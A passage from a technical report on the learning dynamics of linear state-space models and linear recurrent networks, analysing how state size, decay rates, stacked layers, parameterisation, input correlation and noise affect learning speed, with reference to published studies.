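with no N in it. The final time constant is τ/2s for any state size. With C alone and b = 1, the equation is τ du/dt = N(s − λu), and the time constant is τ/(Nλ) instead of τ/(N²λ). This recalculation does not come from the paper. The difference arises because imposing the symmetry before taking the gradient counts each entry's effect N times.

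State size still affects the plateau. If every entry starts at β, the initial strength is Nβ², and the half-time is

(τ/2s) ln(w*/(Nβ²) − 1).

While Nβ² is small, using ten times as many states shortens learning by about 1.15τ/s. The table compares the two assumptions for s = λ = 1 and entries initialized at 0.01. The last two columns give time constants with b fixed at 1.

| N | B and C, shared: half-time | B and C, separate: half-time | C alone, shared | C alone, separate |
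|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ | τ | τ |
| 10 | 0.35τ | 3.5τ | 0.01τ | 0.1τ |
| 100 | 0.023τ | 2.3τ | 0.0001τ | 0.01τ |

The published solution for N states also contains an apparent misprint. For the product p = bc of one pair of shared entries, the equations above give

p(t) = s p₀ e^(2Nst/τ) / (s + Nλp₀(e^(2Nst/τ) − 1)).

The printed formula is missing a factor of N in front of the exponential in the denominator, so at t = 0 it gives the initial value only if N = 1. This omission is separate from the question of shared entries and does not affect the claimed rate. Smékal and colleagues presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2024, and its submission history lists only the original version of 10 July 2024.

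They accompany the theory with simulations on synthetic input-output pairs, including a sweep over N that illustrates the claimed speed-up. Both derivations predict that the half-time falls with N, but the steepness of the curve would distinguish them. With shared entries, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2τ/(Ns), so it becomes ten times shorter with ten times as many states. With separate entries, it takes 2.2τ/s at every state size, and the curves for different N differ only by a shift in time.

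The advantage of shared entries also disappears when time is counted in training steps, because sharing raises the curvature at the solution by a factor of N and so makes the largest stable step N times smaller. The half-time, in units of the final time constant, is ln(w*/u₀ − 1) whether or not the entries are shared.

With separate entries and equal decays, the model is a two-layer linear network with N hidden units and a single, filtered input, so the earlier results on width apply with N in place of h. With a symmetric start, the extra states barely speed up learning because the conserved quantity K is zero. With independent random entries of fixed variance, K is not zero, and the rate grows in proportion to N once N is large.

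### States that decay at different rates

Identical states add nothing to what the model can represent, so practical models give their states different decays. The filtered inputs then differ but remain correlated, because all of them come from the same sequence. For white inputs, the average product of states i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = 1/(1 − aᵢaⱼ).

If only C is trained and every entry of B is 1, the model is a one-layer network whose input covariance is this matrix G, and the eigenvalues of G set the learning rates.

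Identical states are the extreme case. Every entry of G then equals λ, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is Nλ. This eigenvalue gives the factor N for C alone, which arises because all the states change the output in the same direction. States with unrelated signals do not produce this factor.

For two states with decays a = 0.9 and a = 0.99, the eigenvalues of G are 52 and 3.5, so one direction learns 15 times as fast as the other. Scaling each input by √(1 − a²) reduces the ratio to 3.6 but leaves the correlation between the states at 0.56. For decays of 0.90 and 0.91, the correlation is 0.998 and the ratio is about 1,300 even after scaling. Adding a state whose decay is close to an existing one's adds a very slow direction, which slows learning if the target depends on the difference between the two states.

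Liu and Li analyse this problem for many states in continuous time, with white inputs and with A and B fixed. They compare two ways of choosing the eigenvalues of A. S4D-Real uses the real values −1, −2, −3 and so on, which gives G the entries 1/(i + j). The ratio of G's largest eigenvalue to its smallest grows exponentially with the number of states, N, and is about 38 for two states and 1,350 for three.

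S4D-Lin uses complex eigenvalues with real part −½ and imaginary parts π, 2π, 3π and so on. Each state then responds most strongly to a different frequency, so the states overlap little. Liu and Li prove that all eigenvalues of G lie between 0.2 and √2 for any number of states N, provided the readout weights are real. In flow time, every direction of the readout therefore has a time constant between 0.7τ and 5τ.

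As the frequencies move further apart, G approaches half the identity matrix, and every readout weight learns with a time constant of 2τ regardless of N. Adding well-separated states therefore neither slows learning nor speeds it up. This contradicts a general speed-up with state size more directly than the algebra for identical states does.

Separating the states' frequencies can worsen the fit, because the frequencies must also suit the target. Liu and Li tested a target made of closely spaced frequencies and multiplied the model's frequencies by factors from 1 to 256. As the factor increased, the eigenvalues of G became more equal, but the error of the best possible fit grew. When the model's frequencies matched the target's, the fit was good but learning was slow.

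Training B as well makes the states compete. Each state has its own strength uᵢ = bᵢcᵢ, and from a balanced start

τ duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢ(sᵢ − Σⱼ Gᵢⱼuⱼ).

A state grows while its filtered input still correlates with the remaining error, and the other states reduce that correlation as they grow.

In the earlier example with decays 0.9 and 0.99, suppose the target is the first state's filtered input. The second state is irrelevant to the final solution, but its activity is so large that its covariance with the target is 9.2, compared with 5.3 for the correct state. In numerical integration from initial strengths of 0.001, the wrong state's strength grows first. It peaks at 0.165 at about t = 0.5τ, when the correct state's strength is 0.1. The correct state passes half its target strength at 0.84τ, compared with 0.66τ when it is the only state. The wrong state's remaining strength then decays in proportion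 to 1/t.

Adding a state slowed learning here. Scaling the inputs by √(1 − a²) prevents the false start, because the ratio of the two covariances is then 1 to 0.56 and the matching state grows first. With white inputs, the matching state grows first for any number of scaled states, since no state can correlate with the target better than the one that generates it.

### Stacked layers

The appendix of the 2024 paper also gives gradient equations for several linear state-space layers in a row. In the Fourier description, stacking multiplies the frequency responses. If each layer has one state and a fixed A, the learned strength is the product of all the b and c weights, two for each layer. With D layers, the balanced equation is therefore the one for a deep linear network with 2D weight matrices:

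τ du/dt = 2D u^(2−1/D) (s − λu).

Adding a second layer slows learning by adding weight matrices, but it can also speed learning up by filtering the input again, which increases its power. For s = λ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, going from two weight matrices to four raises the half-time from 3.45τ to 15.5τ. With white inputs and a = 0.9, the filtered power rises from 5.3 after one layer to 264 after two. If the target is the fully filtered input, the half-time then falls from 0.66τ to 0.06τ.

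Scaling the input of each layer by √(1 − a²) removes most of this gain. The power after two layers is then 9.5 instead of 264. It stays above 1 because the first layer outputs a correlated sequence. The half-times become 3.45τ for one layer and 1.6τ for two. Whether stacking speeds up learning thus depends as much on the filters and their scaling as on the number of weights.

These calculations cover only linear layers. Practical models such as S4 put a nonlinear function after each layer, which Smékal and colleagues leave to future work.

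### Evidence from practical models

Guan and colleagues ran the closest practical test of a fixed A. They trained S4D with trainable and with fixed eigenvalues on the six tasks of the Long Range Arena, a benchmark that requires long memory. In one task, the model receives an image as a sequence of pixels and must classify whether a path connects two dots. They trained each version with six random seeds and kept the other settings from earlier work.

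With S4D-Lin eigenvalues, fixing A raised the best accuracy on document retrieval from 84.3 to 90.3 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on text, images and the longest path-finding task, and fell slightly on the two remaining tasks. On retrieval, images and the longest path-finding task, the test loss reached lower values sooner.

Fixing A worked well only if its eigenvalues already gave a long memory. When A had the eigenvalues of a random matrix, fixing it lowered the best accuracy on images from 82.0 to 73.3 per cent. Even when the eigenvalues were trainable, the readout weights changed substantially during training. Guan and colleagues suggest that much of the learning in these models may take place outside A, which would make the fixed-A theory more relevant to practice than it might seem.

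The faster convergence is weaker evidence about learning time because it refers to the loss on test data, and a lower test loss does not show that the model fitted its training data sooner. Accuracy on the training data improved less with fixed eigenvalues, which Guan and colleagues interpret as reduced overfitting. They used a state size of N = 32 throughout, so the experiments do not test any of the predicted effects of N.

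On the same benchmark, Liu and Li initialised A so that a randomly chosen tenth of S4D's state vectors had no decay, and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 87.1 per cent. A state without decay violates the stability assumption of the Fourier derivation, and its power on white inputs grows with sequence length, but it remains usable because the sequences are finite. Training could change A afterwards, so the result supports starting with long memory but not keeping A fixed.

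In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026), Seo, Lee and colleagues tested how the best learning rate depends on model size. They trained models containing Mamba layers, which are state-space layers in which the input controls how the state is updated. They varied the width (the number of channels) from 256 to 1,024 and kept the state size of each channel at 16. With the maximal-update parameterisation and the AdamW optimiser, the best learning rate on their grid was the same at every width in all seven architectures, including a pure Mamba model.

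They also tested scaling rules that Vankadara and colleagues derived in 2024 for state-space models whose width and state size both grow. With these rules, the best learning rate changed with width in all six architectures that contained Mamba layers. Under stochastic gradient descent, the rules made the first updates of B and C almost independent of width, as intended, but the dependence returned by steps 100 to 199.

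The comparison does not refute the rules, because their derivation does not assume the simplified discretisation and fixed state size used in the standard Mamba code. Seo and colleagues leave open the case of a growing state size. They also train A and use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update and so changes the relation between gradient size and learning speed that the N and N² claims depend on.

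## Linear recurrent networks that learn their own dynamics

The analogy with a feedforward network no longer holds once training can change the state matrix A, because a recurrent network applies the same recurrent weight at every step of the sequence, whereas a feedforward network uses each weight once per example. An input from k steps ago therefore reaches the output multiplied by the k-th power of the recurrent weight. This one weight has to fit the target's dependence on every delay, and some delays contribute far more to the gradient than others.

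### One weight at many powers

Take one state of the fixed-A model, with input weight b and output weight c, and let training change its recurrent weight a as well. Suppose the network gives its output only at the last step T.

Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, analyse whole networks that reduce to independent states of this kind. They assume that the inputs are white across both dimensions and time steps. They also assume that the covariance between the final target and the input has the same singular vectors at every delay, with only its strengths changing, and that the initial weights are aligned with those vectors.

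Each mode then has three weights, and its task is a list of numbers instead of one. Let s_k be the covariance between the target and the input k steps before the end, and u = cb the learned strength, or gain. In this report's letters, the equations are

τ db/dt = c Σ a^k (s_k − u a^k)

τ dc/dt = b Σ a^k (s_k − u a^k)

τ da/dt = u Σ k a^(k−1) (s_k − u a^k),

with k running from 0 to T − 1. They describe gradient flow on the energy

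E = ½ Σ (s_k − u a^k)².

An error at delay k has weight a^k in the equations for b and c, and weight k a^(k−1) in the equation for a. At a = 0.9, the weight in the equation for a rises from 1 at a delay of one step to 3.9 at ten steps, then falls to 0.29 at fifty. At a = 0.1, it falls to 10^−8 by ten steps.

To compare this with the two-layer network, define the filtered covariance s(a) = Σ a^k s_k and the filtered power λ(a) = Σ a^(2k). For balanced b and c, the three equations become two:

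τ du/dt = 2u (s(a) − λ(a) u)

τ da/dt = u s′(a) − ½ u² λ′(a),

where the prime means the derivative with respect to a. The first is the familiar two-layer equation, and with a frozen it gives the sigmoid of the fixed-A model. When a is free, the covariance and the power that set the learning speed change while the network learns.

A single state can fit the list s_k perfectly only if the list is geometric, s_k = u* a*^k. Otherwise the fit is a compromise between delays. Proca and colleagues point out that the term ½u²λ(a) in the energy then acts like a penalty on large weights, because it grows with both the gain and the memory.

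### Larger and later correlations come first

A feedforward network with whitened inputs and small balanced weights learns modes with larger *s* first. Proca and colleagues find that learning in a recurrent network also depends on when the inputs occurred. If *a* starts below 1, correlations with recent inputs drive learning more strongly than equally large correlations with older ones.

A three-step example with two modes isolates the effect. The first mode has covariances 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at delays 0, 1 and 2, so its target depends mostly on late inputs. The second has the same covariances in reverse order. The table gives the half-times of the gain, starting from u₀ = 0.001, with *a* held fixed at different values.

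| a | Late inputs matter most | Early inputs matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.30τ | 9.23τ |
| 0.5 | 2.63τ | 4.23τ |
| 1.0 | 1.82τ | 1.82τ |
| 1.2 | 1.55τ | 1.36τ |

Both modes have the same total covariance, so a feedforward network that summed the inputs would learn them at the same speed. The recurrent network learns the first mode nearly three times as fast as the second at a = 0.1. The difference disappears at a = 1, where all delays count equally, and the second mode is faster when a is above 1.

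Proca and colleagues tested the claim with all three weights trainable, on sequences of seven steps. One target mode had a gain of 1.1 and a recurrent weight of 0.5, and the other had these values swapped. The first mode was learned faster, although its covariances add up to 2.2 and those of the second to 4.7, so total covariance does not determine the order of learning. However, the experiment does not fully separate timing from size, because the faster mode also had the larger covariance at the last step, 1.1 against 0.5.

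The same weighting makes long delays very slow to learn when the rest of the task gives no signal for learning them. In the fixed-A model, the filtered covariance for a copy of the input delayed by k steps is only a^k, so at a = 0.5 and k = 20 a small gain takes about 524,000τ to grow by a factor of e. Training the recurrent weight does not solve the problem, because its gradient contains both a^(k−1) and the small gain as factors.

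The network never learns some weak correlations. In another of the paper's examples, the target depends only on the first and last inputs. For three steps, *a* stays at zero and the output does not depend on the first input unless that input's covariance is more than half that of the last. For longer sequences, *a* jumps from zero to a large value once the two covariances are roughly equal. A feedforward network with separate modes would learn both correlations, the weaker one later.

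The tests that drop the assumptions support narrower claims, about solutions and stability but not the order in which modes are learned. Proca and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on noisy, unwhitened, four-dimensional inputs to output the sum or the mean of each input over four steps. The theory correctly predicted the final weights, with a = 1 in both cases and a gain of 1 for the sum and ¼ for the mean. It also predicted that only the network trained on sums would work on longer sequences. In a further test with six steps, training was smooth when the targets gave more weight to late inputs, but targets that favoured early inputs pushed a above 1 and left some modes fluctuating.

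*Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning* (Williams, Payeur and Lajoie, 2026) offers a little evidence on the order in which modes are learned. Its networks started without aligned weights and were trained to imitate a linear recurrent network with four separate modes. After a short transient, equations for independent modes predicted the two largest modes well and the smaller ones less well. Larger modes, meaning those with larger recurrent weights, tended to be learned sooner, though the paper does not quantify this, and these runs used an approximate learning rule. A long memory can thus speed up learning if the target also depends on recent inputs, because every delay then adds to s(a).

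### Learning to integrate white noise

The equations above start from aligned weights. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, show how a network can reach alignment from small random weights. Their continuous-time network has N states. It receives one white-noise signal and has to reproduce a leaky integral of it, in which an input from k time units ago has weight e^(−r* k), so a small decay rate r* means a long memory.

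Each entry of the recurrent matrix, the input vector and the output vector starts as a random number with standard deviation σ. The network divides the recurrent matrix by √N, which places its eigenvalues in a disk of radius σ. While all weights are small, the input and output vectors align as they do in a two-layer network. Their product then feeds into the recurrent matrix and adds a growing component along the same direction. One eigenvalue leaves the disk after a time of about

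(τ(1 + r*)/2) ln(1 + 4(1 + r*)/σ).

For r* = 0.2, this is 1.9τ at σ = 0.2 and 3.3τ at σ = 0.02. It depends only logarithmically on σ, as in a two-layer network. Targets with longer memory escape slightly sooner, because their covariance with the filtered input is larger. This is consistent with the exponential slowdown for delayed copies, because a leaky integral depends most on the newest input, so the network has a strong signal from the start.

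After the escape, two numbers describe the whole network, however many states it has: the gain u and the decay rate r of its filter u e^(−rk). They follow

τ du/dt = 2u (1/(r + r*) − u/(2r))

τ dr/dt = u (u/(4r²) − 1/(r + r*)²).

The published versions of these two equations run twice as fast as the paper's equations for the alignment phase. All times here use the slower time-scale of the alignment-phase equations. The gain equation again has the two-layer form, with covariance 1/(r + r*) and power 1/(2r). For r* = 0.2, the covariance triples from 0.83 to 2.5 as r falls from 1 to its target. Learning the memory therefore speeds up learning of the gain, which in turn speeds up learning of the memory.

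This feedback makes the loss drop much more sharply than it does along the sigmoid curve of a feedforward network. Bordelon and colleagues compared the reduced equations with a simulated network of 250 states, and the two agreed very closely. The simulated decay rate sometimes overshot its target and then came back. The equations reproduce this when the gain rises above 1 too early.

The sharpness is easiest to see with the gain frozen at 1 and a target that never forgets, r* → 0. The decay rate then follows

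r(t) = (r₀³ − 9t/(4τ))^(1/3)

and reaches zero at the finite time 4r₀³τ/9, or 0.44τ from r₀ = 1. Halfway through that time, the network's memory 1/r has grown only from 1 to 1.26. It is 2.2 after 90 per cent of the time and 10 after 99.9 per cent. An exponential approach never quite arrives, whereas this one arrives suddenly and stops. Bordelon and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists when the gain is trained too, but they did not derive it.

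For more complicated targets, learning no longer consists of one mode following one curve. A damped oscillation requires a pair of eigenvalues. When training started from very small weights, one eigenvalue and then another emerged on the negative real axis, and the two collided and left the axis as a complex pair. For a sum of three decaying exponentials, eigenvalues collided and separated repeatedly before settling. Both cases had a single input and a single output, where a feedforward network has only one mode. Ordering by the singular values of the covariance cannot be used to predict which of several time-scales within that mode is learned first.

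### Why long memories need small steps

The finite learning time applies to gradient flow. With the gain fixed at 1, the curvature of the loss at the solution is 1/(4r*³), so the largest stable step for gradient descent is proportional to the cube of the decay rate r*. At r* = 0.1, steps of that size cover the distance to the solution in fewer than 100 updates. At r* = 0.01, they need more than 50,000, even though the flow time is slightly shorter.

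Zucchet and Orvieto trace this to the repeated use of the recurrent weight. When a state remembers more past steps, it also carries the effects of more past uses of a, so a small change in a alters the state by a larger amount. This happens even when |a| is below 1 and no gradient explodes in the classical sense. For white input, the mean squared sensitivity of the state to a is

(1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³,

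which grows much faster than the state's own power, 1/(1 − a²). They call the effect the curse of memory.

The effects on learning time follow from the rates near the solution, which Williams and colleagues derived for long sequences of white input under several learning rules. Backpropagation through time computes the exact gradient by sending the error back through all earlier steps. One-step truncation sends it back only one step, so the recurrent weight's update scales an error at delay k by a^(k−1) instead of k a^(k−1). The table applies their formulas to a target gain of 1 with balanced b and c. Rates are in units of 1/τ, and each ratio is the fastest rate divided by the slowest.

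| Target a* | Rate with a fixed | Slowest rate, exact gradient | Ratio | Slowest rate, one-step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 47 | 1.7 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1,300 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the exact gradient converges fastest. This is true in flow time, by a factor of 26 at a* = 0.99, but not in number of steps if each rule takes steps as large as its own fastest direction allows. The number of steps is then proportional to the ratio of the rule's fastest rate to its slowest, and one-step truncation needs about a quarter as many steps as the exact gradient at a* = 0.99. Training a instead of fixing it at the right value only about halves the final rate, but it raises the curvature so much that the number of steps can grow by a factor of thousands.

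They also studied random feedback local online learning, a rule meant to be more biologically plausible. It sends errors back through a fixed random matrix and replaces the recurrent matrix in the backward pass with a fixed multiple of the identity. It converged more slowly than the other two near most solutions. From one starting point close to a solution, it converged to a different solution on the far side of the weight space, which made training much longer.

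Although one-step truncation cannot assign an error to weight changes several steps back, it reaches the same solutions as the exact gradient in this setting because the modes are separate. Williams and colleagues infer that aligned theories leave out whatever makes it hard to assign errors to past events, and they suspect that interactions between modes cause this difficulty.

### Changing the parameters instead of the network

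Since the sensitivity comes from how a enters the model, a different parameterisation can reduce it. Zucchet and Orvieto multiply the input by √(1 − a²), as in the fixed-A model. They also write a = exp(−exp(ν)) and train ν, so that equal changes in ν change a less and less as a approaches 1. The table gives the mean squared sensitivity before and after both changes, with the input factor held constant during differentiation. In the correlated case, inputs k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k.

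| a | White, original | White, changed | Correlated, original | Correlated, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 264 | 0.45 | 3,760 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 251,000 | 0.50 | 4.7 million | 9.3 |

The two changes remove almost all of the dependence on memory length for white input and most of it for correlated input, where the sensitivity still rises eightfold between a = 0.5 and a = 0.99. A perfect correction would require knowing the input's correlations in advance.

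Together, the two changes greatly reduce the number of steps. For white input and targets of variance 1, going from a* = 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate from about 22 to 700 in the original parameterisation, while the ratio stays near 10 with both changes.

Zucchet and Orvieto also trained networks with 64 states to imitate random linear networks with ten states. An ordinary linear recurrent network did much worse as the target's memory lengthened. A linear recurrent unit, which has a diagonal A and includes both changes, did well with a tenth as many parameters. They then converted the first design into the second step by step and were surprised to find that most of the improvement came from restricting A to 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal.

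The dense and diagonal networks had a similar overall range of curvatures, but in the diagonal network each steep direction involved only a few parameters. Adam could therefore take small steps for those parameters and larger ones elsewhere. In the dense network, nearly every parameter affected the steep directions, so Adam took small steps everywhere. Plain gradient descent would not benefit from the diagonal network's arrangement. The comparison used the loss after 10,000 steps, so it measures progress over a fixed number of steps rather than a time constant.

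### Do more states speed up learning?

The learning times in the integration theory do not contain N because Bordelon and colleagues use the mean-field convention, in which learning rates grow in proportion to N. The theory therefore shows that the learning time approaches a limit as N grows, but not whether a larger state speeds up or slows down learning.

Without this scaling, a recurrent network should keep part of the feedforward speed-up at the start of training. While the recurrent weights are negligible, the input and output vectors follow the two-layer equations, so at fixed variance v more states shorten the plateau. But the recurrent matrix limits the width in a way that feedforward layers do not. If its entries also have variance v, its largest eigenvalue has magnitude of about √(Nv) for N states, and the network becomes unstable when this exceeds 1. With v = 0.0001, the limit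 is 10,000 states, about the width at which a two-layer network with s = 1 becomes lazy. A recurrent network can have more states and remain stable only if its recurrent weights start smaller than its input and output weights.

Lazy learning is itself less useful here. A wide feedforward network can fit any linear map with tiny changes to its weights. Bordelon and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide recurrent network in the lazy regime can learn a leaky integral only if

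1 − σ < r* < 1 + σ,

meaning that the required decay rate already lies within the range of the initial eigenvalues. For r* = 0.02, σ would have to exceed 0.98, on the edge of instability. Otherwise the recurrent weights must change substantially, however many states the network has. In simulations with 250 states, the recurrent weights indeed changed more once the target moved outside this range, although the transition was gradual.

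The strength of the initial recurrent connections affects learning time more clearly than their number does. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained only the recurrent weights of a linear network to produce a required final output from a constant input. The initial recurrent matrix was random, with eigenvalues in a disk of radius g. For large networks, their first-order estimate of the learning time is proportional to (1 − g²)² and does not depend on the network's size, N. The estimate at g = 0.6 is 41 per cent of its value at g = 0, and at g = 0.9 it is 4 per cent.

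The gain splits into two equal factors. Stronger initial connections amplify the gradient by 1/(1 − g²), and they amplify the effect of each weight change by the same amount, so a smaller change is enough. But the curvature of the loss rises by the product of the two factors, so at this order of approximation, stronger connections should not reduce the number of steps that plain gradient descent needs when it uses the largest stable step size.

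The speed-up appeared in nonlinear networks trained with Adam on three tasks from neuroscience, including one that requires remembering the sign of the last pulse in each of two channels. These networks had 256 units, enough that adding more no longer changed the course of learning. The number of training epochs fell smoothly as g increased, until the connections became strong enough to make the activity chaotic. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so a smaller required weight change can still reduce the number of steps. Training changed the recurrent matrix mainly along two to ten directions. The initial matrix helped only in its original arrangement, and performance collapsed when Schuessler and colleagues shuffled its entries after training.

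Adding states to a diagonal network can even make optimisation harder. Zucchet and Orvieto found that it brings the eigenvalues closer together, so the steep directions of the loss involve more parameters at once and Adam compensates for them less well. Proca and colleagues compared networks with 4 and 300 hidden units and found that the tangent kernel moved less during training in the wider networks, but they did not measure how long training took.

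### Input variance and correlation over time

When the input is white, its variance affects learning speed as it does in a balanced two-layer network. Raising the variance with the target map fixed speeds up the learning of every weight, including a, in proportion, but raising it with the covariances s_k fixed does not speed up the initial growth.

Correlation between time steps is harder to handle, and most of the theory leaves it out. Proca and colleagues suggest whitening the sequence first, but this changes the task. Suppose neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the target is a geometric filter with a* = 0.5. The covariances between the target and the whitened inputs at successive delays are then proportional to 1, 1.4, 1.51 and 1.48. These values are no longer geometric, so one state can fit the original task perfectly but not the whitened one.

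For a single state, no whitening is necessary. The two equations for u and a hold for any input whose statistics do not change over time, provided s(a) and λ(a) are the covariance and power of the filtered input. For inputs of variance 1, a target with a* = 0.9 and a gain of 1, and a start at a = 0, the gain initially grows at the rate 2/τ if the input is white and at 10.5/τ if neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Growth is faster with correlated inputs because the current input also predicts the effect of earlier ones. The correlation also raises the slowest rate near the solution from 5.7/τ to 27/τ.

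Correlated input makes the flow about five times faster near the solution but triples the number of training steps, because the fastest rate rises from 269/τ to 3,830/τ and the ratio of fastest to slowest rises from 47 to 140. This calculation covers only one state. With several states, correlated input also couples their signals, and neither Bordelon and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues treat that case.

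Two studies solve problems with correlated signals, each by simplifying something else. Schuessler and colleagues use a constant input, the extreme case of correlation, in which every past input equals the current one. The network then only has to learn the correct sum of its filter over all delays, and many different filters have the same sum. For small targets, the output approaches its final value exponentially with a time constant that does not depend on the target, as in a one-layer network. Expanding their solution further shows that the network learns larger targets faster, because growing recurrent weights amplify both the output and the gradient.

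Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Transients*, allow the states of a linear recurrent process to be correlated over time, but give the learner a compressed version of each state and have it predict the next one. Each prediction contains the learner's matrix only to the first power, so training is a linear regression, and the network learns directions in order of their variance, as a one-layer network does.

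In that setting, the way the data are divided into sequences can change the learning speed. Every sequence starts from a random state, and if these starting states vary more along weak directions than the steady state does, many short sequences keep those directions active. In one example the theorem permits, the variances in the steady state fall with rank j as j⁻², those of the starting states fall as j^(−1.6), and the weights of the process fall as j^(−0.25). Ten times as much training then reduces the optimisation error by a factor of 8.7 with short sequences, compared with 5.6 when the steady state dominates. The number of observed dimensions limits how small the total error can become, but does not affect the rate at which the optimisation error falls. Chen and colleagues thus find that learning speed depends on variance but not on width, though their problem has no hidden state to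 learn.

Not all variance inside a recurrent network comes from its input. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, add random noise to the states of the integrating network, with different strengths n in different directions. The noise carries no information about the target but reaches the output through the readout weights, so training penalises those weights. Starting from small weights, a direction grows at the rate

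(1/τ) [√(n²/16 + 1/(1 + r*)²) − n/4],

for a network whose states decay at rate 1 without recurrent input. With r* = 0.2, the rate is 0.83/τ without noise, 0.62/τ at n = 1 and 0.30/τ at n = 4. Small differences are amplified exponentially, so the input, output and recurrent weights all align with the least noisy direction. In the noise-free theory, the initial weights alone determine that direction.

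Higher variance from internal noise therefore slows learning, even though the signal's covariance with the target is unchanged. Noise also unbalances the layers, so that input weights grow and output weights shrink, because a larger input weight strengthens the signal without strengthening the noise. A penalty on large weights prevents the network from overcoming the noise in this way. Vastola and Rajan show that, with such a penalty, the gain falls to zero above a critical noise level and the network learns nothing. Their analysis, too, assumes a single white input.
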